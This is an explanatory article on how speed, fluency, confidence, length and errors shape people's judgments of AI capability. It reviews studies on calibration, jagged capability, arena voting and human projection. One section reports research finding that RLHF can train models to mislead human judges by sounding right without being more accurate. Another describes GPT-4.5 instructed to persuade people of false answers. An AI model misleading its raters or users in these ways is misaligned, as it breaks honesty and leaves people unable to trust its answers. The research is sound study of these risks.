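# How speed, fluency, confidence and errors lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI

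## How to tell whether a judgment of AI capability is too high or too low

Most people who have a view of what artificial intelligence can do have never tested it systematically. They infer how capable a system is from what they notice when they use a chatbot or read about one, such as how fast it answers, how well it writes, how sure it sounds and what silly mistakes it makes. Psychologists call these traits *cues*. The systems in question are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone *overestimates* a system if they believe it succeeds more often than it does on the tasks in question, and *underestimates* it if they believe it succeeds less often. To tell which has happened, we need to know exactly what the person believed and find a measurement of the same thing.

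### Four judgments under one name

A tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent in March. The tenant may want to know whether this answer is right, which a careful reading of the lease will settle. One answer can't show how often the chatbot gets leases right, though. A software company considering building a product on the same model might care about the model's best performance, and would give it many attempts and extra tools and keep the best result. A student deciding whether to go to law school cares about the systems of five years from now, which nobody can test yet.

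The same person can overestimate AI in one way and underestimate it in another. The tenant can accept a wrong reading of the lease and insist the same evening that no AI could do original mathematics, overestimating that one answer and underestimating what the best AI can do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which experienced players drafted AI teammates and could mute one that kept buzzing in with wrong answers. The players still saw the muted AI's suggestions on questions the team discussed together, so a team could distrust an AI to answer alone and still think its ideas worth reading. The teams also erred in both directions. When their own first answer was wrong and an AI had the right one, they failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time, and they gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time.

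*Capability* is what a system can do on a stated task under stated conditions, and *reliability* is how consistently it succeeds on that task over repeated tries and small changes in wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures both by running each question six times. Suppose a model gets a question right on five of the six runs. Those six answers give three different scores, all of them correct. The single-try score, or pass@1, is 83%. The pass@4 score, the chance that at least one of four runs picked from the six is right, is 100%. The pass^4 score, the chance that all four are right, is only 33%, because just five of the fifteen ways to pick four runs leave out the failed one.

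A more capable AI model is not necessarily more reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They ran every task five times and also reworded the instructions. Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years but reliability rose only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study covers two sets of tasks with one agent design for each, so the size of the gap may differ for other tasks and agent designs. Seeing an agent succeed once is some evidence of its capability but very little evidence of its reliability.

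### When a cue misleads

Experience would correct many of these beliefs if people found out which answers were right, but often they don't, and then they have only cues such as fluency and confidence to go on. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants talked through reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had been right so far and 21% of the time if it had been wrong so far. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the adviser's record no longer made a reliable difference.

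The standard account of how people judge from cues is the psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*. A person cannot see the quality that matters, so they infer it from visible traits, which serve as the lens. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates the model with guessing a stranger's age. Grey hair correlates to some degree with age, and Brunswik called this correlation the cue's *ecological validity*. The correlation between grey hair and the observer's guesses is its *cue utilization*. The correlation between the guesses and the true ages is the observer's *achievement*. A cue misleads when the observer gives it more or less weight than its correlation with the true quality justifies.

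Suppose a chatbot's long answers are right 72% of the time and its short answers 68% of the time, but a user estimates 85% for the long ones and 55% for the short ones. The user gives length far too much weight, and so overestimates the long answers and underestimates the short ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the user's estimate of the chatbot's overall accuracy is still correct, at 70%.

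Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, give the equation that ties the parts together. Leaving out a term that is usually small, it reads:

achievement ≈ G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Rₑ stands for how well all the cues together predict the truth, Rₛ for how consistently the judge uses them, and G for how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the most predictive weighting. Because the three terms are multiplied, a judge can do badly without being biased. If the visible traits of an answer predict its correctness only weakly, say at Rₑ = 0.3, then even a perfect reader's judgments will correlate with the truth at no more than 0.3. In one of the 31 studies in the meta-analysis, students guessed people's intelligence from recordings, a task similar to judging AI capability. Their guesses correlated with scores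 on a short intelligence test at 0.22 from sound alone, 0.38 from the picture alone and 0.30 from both. All three correlations are low, and the groups were too small for the differences between them to mean much.

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis, which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) cites, found that human judges also systematically give cues weights that don't match how well the cues predict the outcome. Gor and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI answers. They measured 57 features of the explanations that AI teammates gave for their answers, then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether players chose it. Another model, GPT-4o, rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was, and these ratings predicted correctness with 76% and 72% accuracy. The presence of quotation marks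 (70%) and similarity to the question (66%) predicted the players' choices but were weak guides to correctness. Only the citing of specific clues ranked high as a predictor of both.

These are correlations, and the misplaced weights did limited damage, since the teams with their AIs beat both the humans alone and the AIs alone. The players knew their subject, and when they revised an answer and the two AIs disagreed, they used their own knowledge to decide in three quarters of the cases. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness has much less knowledge to rely on.

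The discussion below focuses mainly on six cues: the speed of an answer, its fluency, its length, the confidence it expresses, the human likeness of the system, and its errors. Unlike the other five, errors are direct evidence about accuracy, though people can still give them too much or too little weight.

### Calibration and discrimination

Here, *user confidence* means the probability people give when researchers ask them how likely an AI answer is to be correct. *Model confidence* means the probability the model assigns to its own answer, read from its internal scores. Either can be wrong in two separate ways.

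*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and the share of answers that are correct. In an example from *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), someone who reports 75% confidence over many answers is well calibrated if 75% of them are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give correct answers higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

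The usual measure of poor calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, and confₘ and accₘ the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. A score of 0 is perfect. Researchers measure discrimination with the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

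In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct, and three users estimate the chance that each answer is correct. Ana says 90% every time. Ben says 90% for 50 answers and 50% for the other 50, but 35 are right in each group. Chloe says 90% for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right.

| User | Average confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
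| Ana | 90% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chloe | 70% | 0 | 0.79 |

Ana overestimates the chatbot's success rate by 20 percentage points. If she learned that the true rate is 70% and gave that estimate for every answer, her calibration error would fall to zero, but she still wouldn't know which answers to check.

If a survey asked Ben how many of the 100 answers were right, he would correctly say about 70. But his confidence is 20 points too high on half the answers and 20 points too low on the other half, so his ECE is as bad as Ana's. If he double-checks the 50 answers he trusts less, he catches 15 of the 30 mistakes, no more than he could expect from checking 50 at random. Chloe catches 24 mistakes by checking only 40 answers.

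Ben's case also shows a limit of the ECE. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that it ignores the direction of the error, so a bad score can mix overconfidence with underconfidence. To show *over*estimation, researchers must also report average confidence minus accuracy. In their experiments, users' confidence was less well calibrated than the models' own internal scores, and it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

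In practice, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on a set of general assistant tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

### Jagged capability, and why a judgment needs a date

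A single success rate, even a correct one, can hide large differences in performance between tasks. A system has *jagged capability* when it succeeds at tasks that people find hard and fails at some they find easy. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Gans also cites a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI improved consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

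*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested three people and six leading models on simple visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such unevenness makes our intuitions about how AI ability carries over from one task to another "dramatically off the mark".

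Gans treats jaggedness as an information problem, because users see a model's average quality but need to know how well it will do the task in front of them. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span but leaves the 80% unchanged, which is how a model can improve at every task and keep surprising people. This is a theoretical argument, and Gans assumes that users' tasks fall anywhere along the bridge. People who have learned where the long spans are can avoid them, but those who haven't may give the system tasks it does badly and keep back tasks it does well.

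*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reviews earlier work on automation by Lee and See, who distinguished the calibration of trust from its *specificity*, meaning how finely trust varies with context. When a system's ability is uneven across tasks, one general level of trust will be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

The tasks AI fails at also change, so a judgment that was accurate a year ago can easily be too low now. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one leading model of the time got wrong at least once in four tries. In the results they published that November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, though they did less well when they had to be right every time. Since one wrong answer from one model was enough to keep a question, the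 older models did not necessarily fail most of them. Still, anyone who judged AI by that summer's failures and held the same view at the end of the year would have underestimated the best models on these same questions.

Users may not notice when a company replaces a model. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could run their final tests. "AI can't count" is therefore too vague to assess, because it omits the model and the date. Others can check a specific claim such as "In July 2026 GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, solved 9 of 85 visual puzzles". That claim remains true after the next release, but it doesn't cover the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since.

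### Four views of what goes wrong

Researchers and commentators have four main views about how people misjudge AI. Some think polished, confident answers make AI look more capable than it is, because people take good prose and a sure tone as signs of accuracy. Others think people judge AI as they would judge a person, and so expect it to find the same tasks hard or easy as they do. A third group thinks the main error is that most people underestimate AI. A fourth thinks people's existing beliefs about AI affect their judgment more than what the system in front of them does.

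## The view that polished and confident answers make AI look more capable than it is

Before chatbots, someone who could write a clear page about contract law had usually studied it. People who didn't know the subject tended to hesitate, misuse terms or run out of things to write, so a reader with no legal training could reasonably take fluent, assured writing as a sign of knowledge. On this view, that sign is unreliable for language models, which write wrong answers in the same clean prose as right ones. Readers who still rely on it overestimate what the models can do.

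Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues argue in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) that readers mistake fluency and coherence for correctness. Training models to predict the next word rewards coherence more than truth. Crude factual mistakes then give way to errors hidden by good grammar, orderly structure and plausible citations. In the team's study, people rated chatbot answers over three rounds. They often failed to separate correctness, relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface features as the tasks got denser. But the team changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so it's hard to know what caused the shift. The team also holds that models only simulate reasoning, but the point about fluency doesn't depend on that, since even a system that reasons well will look better than it is if readers can't see its mistakes.

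This view depends on a model's confident tone having little to do with whether the model is right, and there is a fair amount of evidence for that. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three older models to answer as an expert or as a layperson. The models' stated confidence changed with the role, but their accuracy did not. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found more recent models overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to guess which answer came from a teenager. For five of the six, stated confidence did not indicate whether the guess was right. It mostly reflected which model was answering, because some models were consistently more confident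 than others. This is only one unusual task, and models may do better on others.

Models also seem to favour their own answers. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), their confidence in answers to maths problems was up to 19.5% higher when researchers presented the answers as the model's own rather than a user's.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

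An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues best supports the view. They compared users' confidence in AI answers with the models' internal scores. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The 301 participants, recruited in the United States, each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct without seeing the internal scores.

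In the first part, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table shows the AUC of the models' scores and of the participants' estimates, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Questions | Share the model got right | AUC of model confidence | AUC of user confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
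| GPT-4o (small version) | Trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

A typical participant given one right answer and one wrong one would rate the right one higher about six times in ten. Participants' estimates on the multiple-choice questions were also much too high overall. Those who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging answers in it.

The other 179 participants read explanations whose certainty and length the researchers had varied. The explanations were worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and were either long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or a bare statement of about nine words with no reasons. Each step up in certainty raised user confidence considerably, and each step up in length also raised it.

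Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements, and the team's analysis favoured there being no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues cite a similar effect in human writing. In an experiment on peer review, longer reviews seemed more persuasive and informative even when their content was the same.

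The finding that users overestimate AI may not carry over to ordinary use, because it depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. They spread the questions evenly across the models' levels of confidence, which meant including many that the models got wrong. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the questions right, and the calibration error of users' estimates for it was about 0.29, so users' average confidence can't have been higher than about 84%. If the same people gave the same estimates for a model that gets 95% of its questions right, they would be underestimating it.

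The finding on discrimination is more robust, because AUC doesn't depend on how many of the answers are right. The even spread probably inflated the models' internal scores, though, since it's easier to sort answers when confidence varies widely. The participants also had little knowledge to check the answers against. On the multiple-choice questions they went along with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The result therefore covers people asking about things they don't know, which is a good deal of chatbot use, but not an accountant checking a tax calculation.

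Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence did improve users' judgments, so readers can use expressions of certainty when these mean something.

### Assertive wording and the errors readers miss

Steyvers and colleagues measured how likely people thought an answer was to be right. In an earlier study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people noticed specific errors. The researchers gave models of the time hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. One group of paid raters scored the answers' overall quality, and another marked errors in them. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

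The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the writing was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the authors found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality scores (0.68), though good answers may simply seem more assertive. The study's main weakness is that it used the authors' own checks as the standard of truth, and they acknowledge that these were not strictly unbiased. The models are also long out of date, but this matters less because the study was about how readers judge answers.

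In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's tone affects whether people notice its errors and how much they trust it. Each of 800 participants read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. The researchers planted an error in most of the explanations and varied the tone by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. But confident wording made almost no difference to how much they agreed with the AI or said they would trust it. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.56 for hedged explanations and 2.70 for confident ones.

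The lack of a clear increase in trust for the confident AI is only weak evidence against the view, because a real effect would have been hard to detect. Participants who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for explanations with no error, while those who caught one rated it at 1.99. If catching an error lowers trust by about one point, then reducing the share of participants who catch it by ten percentage points would raise average trust by only about 0.1. That is roughly the difference Park and colleagues observed, and it is too small for a study of this size to confirm.

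Confident wording may have reduced the number of reported errors partly by preventing false alarms. The percentages seem to include the explanations without a planted error, in which 15.5% of readers reported one anyway. Moral questions also have no answer key, so the results may not carry over to questions of fact.

Conversation can be even more persuasive. Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 argue for an assigned answer. In their first experiment, the last question was one that participants were unsure about. The model persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants were right on 51% of these questions before the conversation and 47% after it. In another experiment, talking with the model swayed people much more than simply being told its answer. True answers were more persuasive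 than false ones only among people who were already confident in their own answers. The persuasion rates were high partly because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as it could, which companies don't normally tell a chatbot to do.

### What happens when raters reward style

Most of the data on how people respond to style comes from *arenas*, websites where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The French government runs one called Compar:IA. Its team warned in *compar:IA* (2026) that longer, more confident answers may win even when their information is no better.

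Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this on about 137,000 votes from the site, covering 116 models. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning, after accounting for the other features and for which model wrote it. More bold text (by one standard deviation) was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and more varied vocabulary with 17% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% or 54%. These advantages are small, but when the researchers adjusted the ranking for formatting alone, one of Mistral's large models fell from third place to 24th.

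In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes, but this may be partly because better models write longer answers. Once the analysis controlled for the model and the formatting, length mattered less than lists or bold text.

People voting in an arena can prefer an answer with headings because it is easier to read, without believing it is more likely to be true. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) came closer to measuring that belief by asking people which of two AI responses they found more trustworthy, when one was objectively better. People didn't always choose the better response.

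Raters' preferences affect more than rankings because developers train models on them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. If raters favour assertive answers, training will tend to produce assertive models, whether or not they are more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in 2023, when Llama 2, a model trained this way, was more assertive than other models whose answers raters thought equally good.

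In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They paid people to judge the output, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After the training, people approved the output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but it was hardly any more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, and by about 18 percentage points for programs.

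The evidence is much weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The second model, which scored the answers, never saw the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right but has almost no chance of learning to answer correctly. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, the training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

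Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its training gives it no way to be accurate, but not how often that happens in the training companies actually do.

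Separate evidence suggests that this kind of training affects confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites 2026 work by Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate example answers tend to be well calibrated, while training for reward pushes them towards overconfidence.

### Style sometimes does go with accuracy

Polish is sometimes a sign of accuracy, which weakens this view. Hosking and colleagues found that answers written in complex language contained fewer factual errors, though raters did not notice the difference. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, coherent reasoning was also a sign of a right answer.

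Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted arena rankings for style, compared them with outside benchmarks, and found no sign that the adjusted rankings were better. In *RSI Arena*, human ratings of ten models correlated with the models' benchmark progress at 0.73 before an adjustment for style and 0.72 after it. If style were only a distraction, removing its influence should bring rankings closer to other measures of capability. But a longer answer is sometimes more complete, so correcting for length can remove useful information along with the bias.

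Readers can even give length too little weight. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. In 99.3% of the pairs, the longer piece was also the one intended to be better, so always choosing it would have given a nearly perfect score. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time, so they were clearly not judging by length alone. The researchers' prompts created this link between length and quality, so the result doesn't justify choosing the longer piece elsewhere.

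Explanations can also be informative. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard science and maths problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model.

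| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and after-the-fact arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures are more favorable to explanations. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't raise acceptance of wrong answers. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, differences of a few points mean little, but the results don't show that explanations merely persuade. Still, people who read them accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

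### Whether better models make the problem go away

Palod and colleagues deliberately fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%. They note that when a model is nearly perfect, people who trust every answer are right most of the time, so misplaced trust is rare. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted 75% of the AI's right answers and 54% of its wrong ones, so about 42% of the answers they accepted were wrong. If the model were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, a rough calculation suggests that fewer than 4% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, although they would be no better at spotting mistakes. They would also underestimate the model, accepting only 74% of its answers when 95% were right.

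People would probably become more trusting as they got used to a better model, so the real figures would differ. Still, the calculation separates two claims that this view tends to combine. The first is that readers struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one that reads just as well, and the experiments support this for readers who can't check the answer themselves. The second is that readers therefore overestimate AI. Whether they do depends on how often the model is right on the questions they ask, and the experiments that show overestimation most clearly used questions on which the models failed 37% to 50% of the time.

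Overestimation could persist on harder work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks, and people may well give better models harder tasks. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with a current model and the questions its users actually ask.

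## The view that people judge AI as they would judge a person

A teacher who sees a new pupil solve a hard geometry problem will expect the pupil to manage long division. If the pupil gets long division wrong, the teacher will doubt that the pupil can do geometry. Both inferences are usually right, because people who can solve hard problems can nearly always solve easy ones. On this second view, users draw the same inferences about AI and go wrong because AI often fails at different tasks from people. This view predicts that the same user will overestimate AI on some tasks and underestimate it on others, whereas the view about polish mainly predicts overestimation.

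In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term *human projection* for the habit of assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI.

### How one assumption leads to errors in both directions

Dreyfuss and Raux start with how people judge one another. In their *ability model*, each person has a single level of ability in a field such as maths, and each task has a single level of difficulty. Higher ability raises the chance of success on every task, and greater difficulty lowers it for everyone. Success is better evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is better evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Standardized tests are scored on much the same assumptions.

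Suppose strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 20%. A teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees the pupil's result on one problem. Bayes' rule gives the teacher's new expectations of the pupil.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
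| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| Success on a hard problem | 78% | 59% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 48% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 27% | 34% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 25% |

An easy success changes little, because most pupils would have managed it. An easy failure almost rules out a strong pupil.

Projection enters when a user applies this reasoning to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a user perceives as a mixture:

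perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, the user knows exactly which tasks are hard for AI, and if it is 1, the user assumes that the tasks that are hard for people are also the ones that are hard for AI. The formula describes someone who has a vague idea of what is hard for AI and fills in the rest from what they know about people. λ is higher when that idea is vaguer.

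Suppose the teacher uses the table to judge an AI that solves two thirds of easy problems and two thirds of hard ones. The teacher's forecast drops to 25% after a failure on an easy problem but only to 34% after a failure on a hard one, even though both failures are equally informative about this AI. The teacher may end up expecting too much or too little of it, depending on which answers they happened to see.

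### What people expected ChatGPT to get right

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international maths test for schools, and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% of them right in August 2023. Its success was unrelated to how difficult people found the problems, and it failed about a fifth of those that nearly everyone solved.

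The researchers then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants tried ten problems themselves and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly, which was almost exactly right. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when the true rate was around 80% on both. For every ten-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, their forecasts fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 for people. Participants may still have judged ChatGPT entirely as they would a person, but one who was very able at mathematics. Among those most optimistic about other people, forecasts for people fell by a similar amount, 3.5 points.

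Participants' forecasts barely predicted which problems ChatGPT would get right. When a forecast was ten points higher, actual success was 5.8 points higher for people but only 0.6 points higher for ChatGPT.

In a second task, participants made a forecast for one of the hardest problems, saw how ChatGPT had done on a different problem, and could then revise their forecast. The estimates imply that seeing a success raised the forecast by about 13 points more if the other problem was very hard than if it was very easy. Seeing a failure lowered the forecast by about 6 points more if the other problem was very easy than if it was very hard. Raux said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025) that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

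Dreyfuss and Raux raise another possible explanation for the result for successes. Participants always forecast performance on a hard problem, so someone who simply reasoned from one problem to a similar one would also learn more from a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. But that person would also lower their forecast more after a failure on a hard problem, whereas participants lowered theirs more after a failure on an easy one. The failures are therefore better evidence for projection, although the effect was smaller and a 2026 experiment found no significant extra penalty for errors on easy problems.

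The experiment in *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023) also didn't test whether failing an easy task lowers people's expectations of other easy tasks. Its preregistered plan excluded such tests, partly because participants already expected ChatGPT to get more than 90% of easy problems right, which left little room to see a rise.

How badly projection misleads people depends on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same problems to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. For every ten points of human difficulty, GPT-4's success rate fell by about one point and Bard's by about three. Participants had predicted a fall of 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The same predictions would have been too high for Bard overall, but about right on how much its success rate fell as problems got harder.

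### Delegating easy and hard problems

People seem to act on these beliefs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) covered grammar, travel and questions about images. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to delegate decisions to it, though the link was weaker for images, where people already delegated a lot.

Dreyfuss and Raux set up a delegation task in which projection would be costly. People solved 78% of the easy maths problems and 23% of the hard ones. The AI solved 66% of both. With equal numbers of each, the possible ways to divide the work give these results:

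| Easy problems go to | Hard problems go to | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 50.5% |
| AI | AI | 66% |
| People | AI | 72% |
| AI | People | 44.5% |

Someone who judges AI entirely as they would judge a person won't keep to the best division of problems between AI and people. Suppose a manager starts with that division, giving the AI only the hard problems. The AI solves 66% of them where people solve 23%, so the manager concludes it is more able than people. In the ability model, whoever is more able does better at everything, so the manager gives the AI the easy problems too.

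The AI then solves only 66% of those, which ought to reveal the mistake. But the manager looks for a single level of ability that explains both results. Under the simplest standard formula for test scores, the best-fitting estimate is that the AI solves about 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones. Both figures are far from the true rates, but together they predict the right total number of successes. Both are also higher than the figures for people, so the manager keeps giving the AI every problem.

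Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, someone who judges AI exactly as they would judge a person never settles on dividing tasks between AI and people, even when that would be best. A manager who starts with a low enough opinion of AI may never use it, and so never see evidence that the opinion is wrong. The model predicts that as the technology improves, people will adopt AI too late and then use it for too many tasks.

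In the experiment, participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, 30 on each type of problem, and saw each time whether their pick succeeded. At the end they decided who would do ten more problems of each type, for a larger bonus. One group used an AI called Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group used a "black box" that the researchers described in impersonal language, which they expected to weaken projection.

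At the end, 34% of participants gave everything to Morgan, while 15% gave everything to the black box. Some 55% chose the best split with Morgan, and 73% did with the black box.

The evidence that decisions improved is weaker than the evidence that full delegation fell. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had planned for 300 to 320 participants. The first 309 gave everything to the black box less often, but they were no more likely to choose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that many had misjudged which problems were hard for people. They recruited 117 more, told them which problems were at grade-school level and which at high-school level, and got the figures above. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for better decisions comes from a small follow-up in which the improvement only just reached statistical significance.

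The two presentations also differed in more than human likeness. Some participants may not have known that the black box was an AI, since Raux's plan mentions participants who might "suspect the black box to be an AI". Participants also expected less of the black box from the start, which could by itself have made them delegate less, but the gap in full delegation remained when the researchers controlled for those expectations.

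Participants' final beliefs don't look much like full projection either. After the 60 choices, those who used Morgan put its success rate at 71% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones. On average, they had learned that how hard a problem was for people made no difference to Morgan's success. They were further off about people, whose success rate on easy problems they put at 72%, about the same as Morgan's, when it was actually 78%.

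Too little evidence may have been part of the trouble. On average, participants assigned 14 of the 30 easy problems to Morgan and the other 16 to people. By a rough calculation, about one participant in four would have seen Morgan do at least as well as people on these problems through luck alone. Luck doesn't explain the difference between Morgan and the black box, but it could explain some of the 34%.

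The mistake also did little harm. People who give the AI every problem solve 6 percentage points fewer than they would with the best split, while people who refuse to use it solve 21.5 points fewer. If a fifth of the participants moved from full delegation to the best split, the group would solve only about 1 percentage point more of the problems. The researchers chose success rates that would tempt people to use AI too much, and a wider gap on the easy tasks would make overuse more harmful.

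### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

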